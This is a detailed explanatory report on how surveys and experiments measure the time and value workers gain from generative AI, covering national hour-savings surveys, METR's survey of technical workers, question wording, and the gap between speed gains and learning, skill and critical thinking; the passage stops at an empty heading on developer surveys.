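# Self-reported productivity gains from generative AI at work, and the evidence on understanding, skill and critical thinking

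## What users are asked, and what their answers could show

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to requests in ordinary language. A worker who drafts a report with a chatbot, its most familiar form, might say afterwards that it saved two hours. A listener could take this to mean that the drafting went faster, that the worker produced more over the whole week, that the report was as good as it would have been otherwise, that the worker understood its contents, or that the worker could write the next one alone. Any of these can be true while the rest are false. One worker may finish a report in a third of the usual time but be unable to answer questions about it. Another may understand every line but spend the time saved on slides that nobody requested.

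At work, people use chatbots to draft and summarise documents, translate, look things up and write code, either on a separate website or inside existing programs. Agents can also run programs, change files and work through many steps of a job with little supervision. By May 2026, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, coding agents could complete some software projects lasting days or weeks on their own. Because these tools take over such different amounts and kinds of work, a finding about "AI" means little without the date and the product.

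### Speed, value and output per hour

Speed gain is how much faster a task gets done with AI. If a report took one hour with a chatbot and would have taken three without it, the speed gain is a factor of three. The time saved is two hours, which researchers often divide by the total hours worked. In a 40-hour week, that gives 5%. So "three times as fast" and "5% of the week saved" can both be correct for the same task.

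Neither figure measures what the time was worth. Value gain is how much more a worker's whole output is worth with AI, to the worker, the team or the employer. It differs from the gain in speed because people shift towards work that AI has made quick, including work that would not otherwise have been worth doing. Economists call this shift task substitution.

METR, which uses the word "uplift" for all such gains, separates three quantities. Write t₀ and t₁ for the hours that each kind of task takes before and after AI, and x₀ and x₁ for how many of each a person does before and after. Then:

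- uplift on old tasks = sum of t₀x₀ ÷ sum of t₁x₀
- uplift on new tasks = sum of t₀x₁ ÷ sum of t₁x₁
- uplift in value = value of x₁ ÷ value of x₀

Under some simplifying assumptions, the value figure lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is the lowest because it leaves out what people gain by spending more time on the work that AI speeds up most. Uplift on new tasks is the highest because it counts the time that tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks that people would never have taken on. The three figures differ even for an engineer who only writes code and documents. The ordering assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. METR acknowledges that the ordering could reverse in practice.

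The time saved on a task can be far greater than the value gained. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note, use the name "Cadillac task" for something a person would never have done when it took much longer but now does freely. In their example, one of the two started building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one at the first attempt. The agent cut months of work to minutes, but the benefit was modest. This person had built almost no such apps before, which is a sign that they were worth little. When researchers ask how long last week's work would have taken without AI, they are asking about the tasks people do now that they have AI, including Cadillac tasks, so even an honest answer can overstate the gain in value.

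Measured productivity is output per hour, calculated from timing, records or accounts rather than anyone's opinion. For a whole economy, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, defines labour productivity as the ratio of real output (goods and services produced, adjusted for price changes) to hours worked. Its count of hours excludes paid leave but includes coffee breaks and machine downtime. If a worker finishes a 40-hour week's work two hours early and spends the time on a long coffee break, output, hours and measured productivity are unchanged. If the worker goes home instead, hours fall to 38 and output per hour rises by about 5%. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2025) raises the possibility that workers who finish sooner without their employer's knowledge take the difference as leisure on the job, which would make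 them better off without changing measured productivity.

### Hours, ratings and comments

A self-report is a person's own answer about their work or abilities, rather than something a researcher timed, tested or recorded. It can be a number of hours, a rating on a scale, or a comment in the person's own words.

The best-known version of the hours question comes from a November 2024 survey of US workers, reported in a St. Louis Fed post. The researchers reminded respondents how many hours they had worked the week before, told them to imagine that week without generative AI, and asked "How many additional hours of work would you have needed" to get the same amount done. The question is counterfactual, so respondents have to estimate the answer rather than remember it. Its strength is that the answers are in hours, which researchers can average over an occupation or a country and compare with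 hours worked.

The answer options limit what the survey can show. The St. Louis Fed now publishes a data series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, in which respondents choose among brackets that run from less than one additional hour to more than four, and everyone who did not use the tools counts as zero. A worker who saved five hours is therefore in the same bracket as one who saved twenty. There seems to be no bracket for someone whom the tool slowed down. The series also doesn't count an hour that someone who never uses AI spends fixing a colleague's AI draft.

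Researchers can also ask a counterfactual question about value. In its survey of technical workers in early 2026, METR asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another version, it asked how many people with the respondent's skills but no AI the team would have to hire as a replacement. These questions are closer to what an employer wants to know, but they are also harder to answer, as METR admits.

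Rating scales can cover things that have no natural unit. In *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia*, AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 Saudi nationals between June and August 2025 and asked those who used generative AI to rate its effect on seven things on a five-point scale, including speed of completing tasks, quality of output, understanding complex information, confidence in decisions and critical thinking. Because each user rates all seven, researchers can see where users think the tool helps most and where they have doubts. But the ratings don't show amounts, so "positive" may mean ten minutes a week to one person and a whole day to another.

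The labels on a scale can also change what a rating means. AlDakheel and colleagues describe their scale as running from "very negative" to "very positive" in their methods, but from "very low" to "very high" in their results. A 3 means that AI made no difference under the first pair of labels and a middling benefit under the second. They then convert scores to a range of 0 to 100 by subtracting 1, dividing by 4 and multiplying by 100. A 3 becomes 50, which looks like half a benefit even if the respondent meant none. On a separate item, respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much reliance on AI harms communication, writing and problem-solving. They give one number for all three, so someone who worries only about their writing cannot show that.

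The Saudi questionnaire ended with optional, open questions. Answers to such questions can bring up a use or a worry that no researcher thought to list. They can also give reasons, and a respondent may value the speed and distrust it in the same sentence. But they are poor evidence of how common a view is, because a person who does not mention critical thinking may still be anxious about it, and because somebody has to sort the comments into themes.

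### Doing the work, learning from it and checking it

The answers to these questions don't establish whether the worker learned anything. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person visibly does during a task with whatever support is available, from learning, which is a lasting change in knowledge or skill that the person can apply elsewhere unaided. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) give the example of a student who crams the night before an exam, does well and soon forgets the material. They argue that research on AI in education has often confused the two, treating better essays written with a chatbot as proof that students had learned more.

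Retention and transfer tests distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding. In a retention test, people return to the same material after a delay, while in a transfer test they apply the same idea to a new problem. For a worker who used a chatbot on a report, a retention test might mean explaining the report's argument a week later without the chatbot, and a transfer test might mean drawing conclusions from a new set of figures. People usually say "It helped me understand" while the explanation is still on the screen, when they are most likely to feel that they understand and least able to judge whether they do.

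If the tool is always available and reliable, an employer may only need workers to perform well with it. Workers' ability without the tool matters when it fails or when someone has to judge whether its answer is good.

Learning can lag behind performance because of cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, to a tool. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), defined it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting the head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a study of information seeking, contrasts the narrow, low-level tasks that earlier digital tools took on with those that people can now hand to generative AI, including synthesis, comprehension, reasoning, planning and decision-making.

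Offloading mental work is not a loss in itself, since few people would be better off memorising their appointments. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) centres on the distinction between offloading that helps and offloading the work that a task exists to teach. A learner can ask a chatbot for a hint and carry on, or ask for the whole solution and leave most of the thinking to the machine. Similarly, two junior analysts would both report that a chatbot saved them time if one
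 let it format the references, which gives up nothing important, and the other let it decide what the figures imply, which skips the part of the job that teaches someone to be a senior analyst.

Checking AI output is another separate outcome. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of tests and questionnaires on competent AI use, distinguishes knowledge of AI from what people do when an AI output makes a factual claim, and both from how they divide work with the system. Someone can know a lot about language models and still rely on them poorly, or verify every source without being able to explain how the model works. Using agents involves further decisions, such as how much access to grant and whether to accept an agent's report that it ran the required checks without confirming it.

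Whether people check an AI's work depends partly on how sure they feel. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of a memory test in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*. Someone who believes they got 75% of the answers right, and did, is calibrated. A higher guess would be over-confidence and a lower one under-confidence. But the same person might have no idea which answers were wrong. Psychologists call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity. It may be more useful than calibration for anyone reviewing an AI draft, because a reviewer who knows that five of their twenty judgements are probably wrong, but not which five, still has to recheck all twenty.

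Critical thinking means analysing, checking and judging claims before accepting them. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) take the philosopher Robert Ennis's definition, reflective thinking about what to believe or do, and adapt it to dealing with AI systems and their output. Researchers measure critical thinking in three ways, so two studies with the term in their titles may have measured quite different things.

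Lau and colleagues built a 13-item questionnaire in which people rate how far they verify AI output, want to understand how the systems work, and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. The answers show how people see their own habits.

Another method is a test with right and wrong answers. Many researchers use short puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. These are quick to give, but *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats them as only a partial measure of critical thinking, and Lau and colleagues object that scores depend partly on numeracy and on whether a person has seen the puzzles before. In their own test, which is closer to office work, participants judged twelve statements, six true and six false, inside a chatbot window. Half the statements came with a link to a page with the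 relevant evidence. The rest had a broken link, a link to an irrelevant page or no link. Answering "unsure" earned no credit.

The last is behaviour, meaning whether a person opens the source, searches elsewhere or asks a colleague. Lau and colleagues measured this by asking participants afterwards how many statements they had verified and how. Such self-reports are weaker evidence than a log of clicks. How much a person checks also may not match their score, since they can get a statement right from memory without checking anything.

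### What surveys, experiments and records can establish

A survey can show what people believe and what they say they do, across more jobs and places than a laboratory study could include. It can also cover things that computers don't log, such as worry about losing a skill. It cannot show whether the beliefs are true, because people can be wrong about themselves. Their estimates of their own speed, for example, can differ widely from their measured speed. AlDakheel and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds good. The results also depend heavily on who replies. AlDakheel and colleagues' questionnaire spread partly through WhatsApp, LinkedIn and X, which tends to reach people who are already online and interested. This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks studied differ from those left out.

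In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to groups with or without AI. With enough of them, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the tool. A score taken while participants still have the chatbot measures their performance, while measuring learning requires a later test without it. Random assignment also does not remove selection into the experiment. In a February update on its trials with software developers, METR (2026) reported that this selection was growing, which it attributed mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI and partly to a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some developers also said that they now attempted different tasks that suited AI, so a difference in time might not represent a difference in value.

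Workplace records show what people produced in their real jobs over months or years, without relying on anyone's memory. On their own, they seldom show why output changed, because the teams that take up AI first may differ from the others in ways that also affect output. They also cover only the output that the system counts. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the amount of code that staff at the AI company Anthropic had merged, meaning added to the shared code base, to estimate what the researchers had gained. Coding is only part of research, so an increase in code does not mean an equal increase in research. Kwa (2026) also had to assume that each new line was as good and as concise as the old ones.

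## National surveys of the hours workers say they save

Most published figures for the time that US workers save with AI come from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming added questions about generative AI to it in 2024, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now publishes the answers every quarter. In spring 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Workers used it in 6.3% of all work hours and said it saved them time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. Other surveys from the same year report quite different headline figures, partly because they cover different people and offer different answers to choose from.

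### The Real-Time Population Survey

About 5,000 people complete the survey each quarter. They come from an online panel of about 15 million run by the survey company Qualtrics. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each completed survey costs $5.50, of which the respondent receives 30% to 50%, or $1.65 to $2.75. The panel is not a random sample of the population, so the researchers set quotas for characteristics such as age, education and income, and weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's main monthly survey of employment.

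The survey's results come close to official figures on hours worked, earnings, time with the same employer and working from home, none of which the quotas target. Its figure for ChatGPT use also agrees with one from a survey that recruited people through randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access. These are good reasons to trust the survey on how many people use AI, but they don't show that users can accurately estimate the hours it saves them.

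Only workers who used generative AI for their job in the previous week are asked how much longer that week's work would have taken without it. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) put the same question to workers in seven countries, with six possible answers: less than 1 hour, 1 hour, 2 hours, 3 hours, 4 hours, and more than 4 hours. They count "less than 1" as zero and "more than 4" as five, then divide by the hours the person worked. They describe this as conservative, and it is, because someone who saved 50 minutes, for example, counts as having saved nothing.

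In November 2024, when the question was first asked, 33.0% of users reported saving an hour or less, 26.4% two hours, 20.1% three hours and 20.5% four or more, according to the St. Louis Fed. Among people who used AI every day that week, 33.5% reported saving four hours or more, compared with 11.5% of those who used it on a single day. The average reported saving was 5.4% of working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week.

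The St. Louis Fed series covers all workers, with zeros for everyone who did not use AI:

| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved |
|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% |

The FRED Blog gives 1.6% as the starting point, which is the value for early 2025. Some jobs are well above the average, such as management occupations, where the St. Louis Fed figures rise from 2.5% in late 2024 to 3.5% in early 2026.

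Hours saved grew by 54% between the first and last quarters in the table. Over almost the same period, the share of workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, an increase of 39%. So most of the growth came from more people using AI, and relatively little from each user saving more. If users work typical hours, dividing 2.17% by 39.2% gives an average saving of about 5.5% per user in spring 2026, barely above the 5.4% of November 2024. This is surprising given how much the tools improved in those 18 months. One possible reason is that the top bracket groups all large savings together. If a programmer's savings rose from six hours a week to 20 after switching from a chatbot to a coding agent, the series would not change.

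The researchers have also revised their 2024 figures for how many people use AI. Their survey originally followed the question order of the Current Population Survey, which began asking about home computers in 1984 and the internet in 2001. Deming told Harvard University (2024) that this let them compare the spread of generative AI directly with that of the earlier technologies. With that order, the survey found that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024 and 28.1% of workers used it for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives 45% and 33% for the same month. The St. Louis Fed attributes the revision to "a change in the sequencing of survey questions".

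The St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reported that adoption among adults had risen by 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%. The earlier figure had been revised to account for a change in the questionnaire. Measured from the original 39.4%, the rise would have been 15 points, a third of it due to the questionnaire. The change seems not to have affected the estimate of time saved for November 2024, which was originally 1.4% of all work hours and is 1.41% in the current series.

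### From hours saved to productivity

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) contains the survey's most widely quoted calculation, which converts users' time savings of 5.4% into a 1.1% rise in productivity across the whole economy.

A single user's reported time savings convert directly into a gain in output per hour. Someone who did in 40 hours what would have taken 42.16 without AI produced 5.4% more per hour (42.16 ÷ 40 = 1.054).

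The average saving falls from 5.4% of hours among users to 1.4% among all workers, counting non-users as zero. This implies that users made up about 26% of the total (1.4 ÷ 5.4). That matches the 26% of workers who said they used generative AI for their job at all, but it is higher than the 21.8% whom the St. Louis Fed counts as having used it in the previous week. Using 21.8% would give an average saving nearer 1.2%, unless users work much longer hours than other people.

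For the last step, from 1.4% to 1.1%, the researchers put hours worked, hourly wages and time saved into what they call a standard model of aggregate production. Models of this kind normally treat output as coming from buildings and equipment as well as labour, so 1% more effective labour yields less than 1% more output. If labour's share of output were 65%, for example, a saving of 1.4% would raise output by about 0.9%. Accounting for wages raises the estimate, because an hour saved by a well-paid manager counts for more than one saved by a cleaner, and workers in well-paid jobs tend to report larger savings. The resulting productivity gain is about four-fifths of the percentage of hours saved. The proportion is almost the same in a later estimate, in which the researchers converted savings of 1.6% in early 2025 into a productivity gain of 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity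 is finally hitting the real economy*. Applying the same fraction to the 2.17% of spring 2026 would give a gain of about 1.7%.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Respondents can estimate how long a week's work would have taken without AI, and their errors cancel out.
- The work was as good as it would have been without AI, and worth the hours it would have taken. A Cadillac task that nobody would have attempted without AI counts in full.
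- An hour saved is worth what the worker earns in an hour.
- Non-users neither gain nor lose from their colleagues' use of AI.
- Workers turn the time they save into output.

The researchers single out the assumption about output, since people may keep the time they save as leisure on the job. Taken literally, their survey question excludes such time. A worker who finished early and idled for two of their 40 hours could have done the same work in 40 hours without AI, so the correct answer would be zero additional hours. But many people probably hear a simpler question, "How much time did AI save you?", and would answer two. The calculation would then count two hours of idling as extra production. The 1.1% figure is therefore better read as a potential gain, the word Bick, Blandin and Deming use, than as an estimate of what the economy had already gained.

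The researchers calculate that a gain of 1.1% implies that workers are 33% more productive in each hour that they use AI, which is in line with the average from several randomised experiments. This check on the size of the gain is weaker than it sounds, because from respondents' answers about the days and minutes they used AI, the researchers could say only that assisted time was between 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours (this 5.4% is unrelated to the 5.4% that users saved). Dividing 1.1% by the midpoint, 3.35%, gives 33%. The ends of the range give 85% and 20%, and most experimental results would fall between those.

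It also reverses an earlier calculation. In September 2024, before the survey asked about time saved, the St. Louis Fed post took a typical gain of 25% from the experiments and multiplied it by the share of work hours in which people used generative AI, then 0.5% to 3.5%. That gave a productivity gain of 0.1% to 0.9%.

For 2026, dividing hours saved by hours assisted gives an estimate of the speed gain without an economic model. The spring figures give 2.17 ÷ 6.3, or about 0.34, so people reported saving roughly 20 minutes for each hour of work with AI. By that estimate, they did in an hour what would otherwise have taken about an hour and 20 minutes, working about 1.34 times as fast on average across everything they used the tools for.

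An additional hour with AI may save less than 20 minutes. Comparing occupations in November 2024, the St. Louis Fed found that when the share of hours worked with AI was 10 percentage points higher, time saved was only 1.7 points higher, or about 10 minutes per additional hour of use. Workers in computing and mathematics used AI in nearly 12% of their hours and saved 2.5%, or 0.21 hours per hour of use. Those in personal services used it in 1.3% of their hours and saved 0.4%, or 0.31 hours per hour of use. People may start with the tasks where AI helps most, and the survey's top bracket for time saved hides some of the heaviest users' savings.

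The ratio also depends on how researchers estimate the time people spend using AI. In *Mind the Gap*, users across the seven countries spent an average of 3.19 hours a week using it and saved 1.92, a ratio of 0.6 rather than 0.34. The difference may be partly because the researchers counted anyone who used AI for more than four hours a day as using it for exactly four, which lowers the estimated time and raises the ratio.

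### Three other US surveys

In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked workers a similar question but let them answer that AI had not helped. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that, among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, 10% said it saved no time and 3% said it made their work take longer. Another 25% said it saved them less than an hour, 31% one to two hours, 15% three to four hours and 15% more than four.

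The Bureau asked people who had used AI in the last week how many additional hours they would have needed to finish "their work" without it. The article never explicitly states the period the answer covers, but the natural reading is a total for the week. In the full headline, workers "Completed Tasks One to Two Hours Faster", and some press reports presented the savings as hours per task. The article's description of the question does not support that reading, which would also give implausible totals, because somebody who used AI for two tasks a day could have saved 10 to 20 hours a week.

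Adding options for no saving and lost time makes little difference to the average. About 13% of users told the Census Bureau that AI had saved them no time or slowed them down. In the Real-Time Population Survey, they would presumably have picked "less than 1 hour", which *Mind the Gap* counts as zero. The average saving in the Census data is about 1.8 hours if we count each bracket at its midpoint, the top one at five hours, and users whom AI slowed down at a loss of one hour. This rough figure is not far below the 2.2 hours from the Real-Time Population Survey. The extra options matter more for claims about individuals, because a survey without them can't identify the users who saved nothing or lost time.

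In July 2026, Ipsos polled 1,103 employed adults for the research organisation Epoch AI. It asked about ten common tasks, such as analysing data or reading work documents, instead of whole weeks of work. Ipsos recruits its panel by sampling addresses at random, unlike the panel used for the Real-Time Population Survey. The margin of error is 3 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for smaller groups (Ipsos, 2026).

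In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), workers said that 37% of tasks took less time than before when AI helped with part of the task, and 53% did when AI did most or all of it. About one task in six took longer, regardless of how much of it AI did. This rate of slowdowns is far higher than the Census Bureau's 3%, but the two are compatible because a person can lose time on one task and still save time over the week. Epoch AI also notes that a task may take longer because the worker now does more of it or does it better.

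In Epoch AI's poll, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, including only 6% with no changes at all. They made more extensive revisions to 27% and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how little editing an output needed and whether it saved time. Light editing might mean that the draft was good or that the worker did not check it closely, and the poll cannot distinguish between these.

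In the same poll, 20% of workers said AI now mostly or entirely handles at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor. The question about hours saved can miss the time saved on such tasks. If a manager who used to send figures to an analyst now has a chatbot analyse them, the hours saved are mostly the analyst's, and the manager may spend longer on the task than before. The manager could answer "less than 1 hour", and the analyst, who might not use AI, would count as saving no time.

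Northeastern University's survey is much larger. It covered 38,375 adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and Time at Work* that 45% of workers used AI for their jobs at least once a month, and that 33% of all workers both did so and saved at least an hour a week. Half of all the hours saved went to 8% of workers, and 9% of workers said they saved eight hours or more a week. Graduate degree holders were nearly three times as likely as high school graduates to save at least an hour a week (59% against 20%). In information and technology, 74% of workers saved that much, compared with 20% in hospitality and service jobs.

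This unevenness suggests that the top bracket of the Real-Time Population Survey leaves out a lot of the time saved. If the 8% of workers with the largest savings each save at least eight hours a week, their savings come to at least 0.64 hours per worker averaged over the workforce. Since that is half the total, the total must be at least 1.28 hours per worker, or 3.2% of a 40-hour week, compared with 2.17% in the Real-Time Population Survey. The *Mind the Gap* coding would count each of those workers as saving five hours, however many they reported.

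Northeastern's respondents may also exaggerate, or the sample may contain too many enthusiasts. It is a nonprobability sample: the researchers recruited people from online panels, with quotas in each state for race and ethnicity, age and gender, rather than drawing them at random from the population. Weighting can correct for having too few older people or too few without a degree, but not for the possibility that people who answer online surveys are keener on AI than others of the same age and education. The large sample keeps random error small, but it would not remove that kind of bias.

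Northeastern also asked whether employers had come to expect more work since AI became available. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said yes, compared with 25% where only a few people did. This suggests that workers may not get to keep much of the time they save where AI is common, which bears on the assumption that saved time becomes output. The evidence is only suggestive, because demanding employers may be the ones who push AI hardest, and employers may not get the extra work they expect. Lazer and colleagues also report that 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour, compared with 67% of other users, but employers may train the people whose jobs have the most to gain.

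### Europe and the United States

*Mind the Gap* compares the US with Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. The researchers surveyed about 5,000 workers in each country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026, again using an online panel with quotas and weights. In the 2026 round, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the European countries. Workers reported saving 2.3% of all work hours in the US and an average of 1.4% in Europe, ranging from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the UK.

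The difference between countries comes mainly from how many people use AI. Among users, the average saving ranged only from 4.8% of hours in the lowest country to 6.1% in the US. Roughly half of the gap in use remained after the researchers accounted for differences in workers, occupations, industries and firm sizes, but almost all of it disappeared once they added whether an employer encouraged staff to use AI. This is a correlation too, since firms may encourage AI where it is already useful.

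Bick and colleagues then looked for signs of AI in official productivity statistics. For 29 European countries, they compared the share of firms in each industry that used AI in 2025 with the growth of the industry's output per worker, after removing differences common to a whole country or a whole industry. Industries with 10 percentage points more adoption had roughly 2 to 5 points more cumulative growth in the years up to 2024. As a check, they repeated the analysis for 2015 to 2019, before the recent advances in AI, and found almost no relationship. The result for 2022 to 2024 held in every version they tried, but the result for 2019 to 2024 was no longer statistically significant when they left out utilities, where productivity is especially erratic. In the US, where they had to use a simpler method, industries with 10 points more adoption among workers had 3.7 points more growth between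 2019 and 2025, relative to each industry's earlier trend.

The researchers emphasise that none of this shows that AI caused the growth, and the size of the relationship also gives reason for doubt. If 10% more of an industry's workers use AI and each saves 6% of their hours, the industry saves about 0.6% of its hours. The US relationship is six times as large. AI might raise output in ways that workers don't think of as saving time, or firms might use other kinds of AI that the question about generative AI doesn't cover. But a simpler explanation is that industries that were already growing quickly, such as software, were also the first to take up AI. The timing fits this explanation, because the researchers measured adoption in 2025, at the end of a period that began in 2019 and included three years in which hardly anyone had a chatbot at work.

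### Why the headline figures differ

The phrase "a third" refers to different results in two of the 2026 headlines. In the Census survey, 31% of people who had used AI in the previous week said they saved one to two hours, while in Northeastern's, 33% of all workers said they saved an hour or more. The Census figure comparable to Northeastern's 33% is about 23% of all workers. In the Census survey, 55% of workers used AI for at least one job task, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week, or about 39% of all workers. Of that group, 61% said they saved at least an hour.

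The surveys can also be compared by average hours saved in a 40-hour week. The Census and Northeastern rows are rough calculations from the published shares.

| Survey | Hours per user | Hours per worker, including non-users |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis Fed, spring 2026 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Bick and colleagues, US, 2025–26 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | about 1.8 | about 0.7 |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | at least 2.8 | at least 1.3 |

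Northeastern counts anyone who uses AI for work at least monthly as a user, while the other three surveys count people who used it in the previous week.

All of these figures are means, which a few heavy users can raise a great deal. US workers save close to an hour a week on average, but the median saving is zero in the first three surveys, because fewer than half of workers had used AI in the previous week. In Northeastern's survey the median is less than an hour. The mean and median are closer among users, at 2.2 hours and two hours in November 2024.

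Differences between the samples probably explain less of the spread in estimated time savings than one might expect. The Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey both find that about 39% of workers used AI in the previous week, even though the Census definition of AI is broader and includes voice recognition. Northeastern's 45% for monthly use matches the Real-Time Population Survey's figure for workers who use generative AI for their jobs. The surveys produce mostly similar estimates of how many people use AI but different estimates of how much time each user saves, because question wording and the choice of brackets have the most influence on the time estimates.

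## How the question and the respondent change the answer

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had changed their work, asking one question about speed and three about value. The median reported speed gain was 3x, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. The same people answered every question, so the differences come mostly from what METR asked and how respondents understood it.

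### METR's survey of technical workers

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic.

METR told respondents to count as valuable whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. In separate questions, it asked how many months the same value would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

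METR designed the questions about months and fractions to match, so someone who answers "two months" to one should answer "half" to the other. But the two questions gave noticeably different results. METR also expected the question about copies to produce the largest numbers, because people who share a job lose time coordinating, but it did not clearly do so. Wording alone could therefore change the reported gain in the value of people's work from 40% to 100%.

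For one of the value questions, METR also asked about other dates. The median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the gain of about 32% that developers in METR's experiment at the time thought they were getting. People seem to remember their earlier beliefs fairly well, but the experiment showed that those beliefs were far too optimistic.

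To find careless answers, METR gave each respondent points for contradictions. Reporting a gain in speed but a loss in value, or the reverse, earned three points. Answers about months and copies that differed by a factor of three or more earned one point. METR removed the 10 of 359 respondents who scored more than five points. This cut-off was lenient, since only about a third of respondents had no flags. The most common problem was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%.

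Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated, which suggests that respondents were not answering carelessly. The correlation does not show that their answers were accurate, because someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output can report this consistently however the question is worded.

METR also asked what respondents would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. METR considers this weak evidence. It had an AI model estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employees are also poor judges of what a tool is worth to their employer, who receives most of the benefit.

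METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have corrected their estimates after reading METR's earlier findings about overestimation, or overcorrected them. Their work may also differ from other people's, or leave them less room to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

At the other extreme, seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR reviewed these in detail. It could see the public results of two respondents' work and is confident that both overstated their gains. Two more described abilities that METR doubted their agents had. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two. The highest answers should therefore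 carry little weight, though these seven cases cannot show how far off a typical answer of 2x is.

The sample is the survey's biggest weakness. METR found people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2% of those it emailed took part. It paid roughly 70% of participants an average of $200 each. The payments may have attracted some people with no strong views, but the group was still small and unusual.

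### A dashboard worth two hours

METR's main explanation for the gap between speed and value is task substitution. Suppose a worker used to do 40 hours of usual work a week. With AI, the worker does 39 hours of it and spends the remaining hour building a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The dashboard is only as useful as two hours of the usual work.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
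|---|---|---|
| How much faster was the dashboard? | 10 ÷ 1 | 10x |
| How many more hours would the week's work have taken without AI? | (39 + 10) − 40 | 9 hours, or 22.5% of the week |
| How much more was the week's work worth? | (39 + 2) ÷ 40 | 2.5% more |

All three answers are correct. The time-saved figure is nine times the value gain because it counts a Cadillac task as the full ten hours of work. In the national surveys that count every saving above four hours as five, this worker's saving would be 12.5%, still five times the value gain. But if the employer had been about to pay somebody to build the dashboard by hand, the dashboard would have been worth the full ten hours, and the value gain would also have been 22.5%.

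Substitution can produce a large gap between gains in speed and gains in value, even when none of the work is frivolous. In one of METR's theoretical examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day between documents and pieces of code, and needs a balance of both. AI cuts the time for a piece of code from five hours to one, while a document still takes one hour. The engineer produced four documents and 0.8 pieces of code a day before AI, and produces four of each afterwards. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3x, but its value is only about 2.2 times as high as before. These figures are fairly close to the survey's medians.

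METR had expected a wider gap between the speed and value answers. If someone spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, the speed gain for the whole week is 3.9x. METR suspects that many respondents thought about speed even when asked about value, which may be why the gap was not wider. If so, the value answers are also too high.

A METR researcher found similarly large savings in records of Claude Code sessions. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that in January 2026, seven of METR's technical staff completed their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. The researcher believes their overall productivity rose by much less and treats the figures as a rough upper limit.

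### Two surveys of developers

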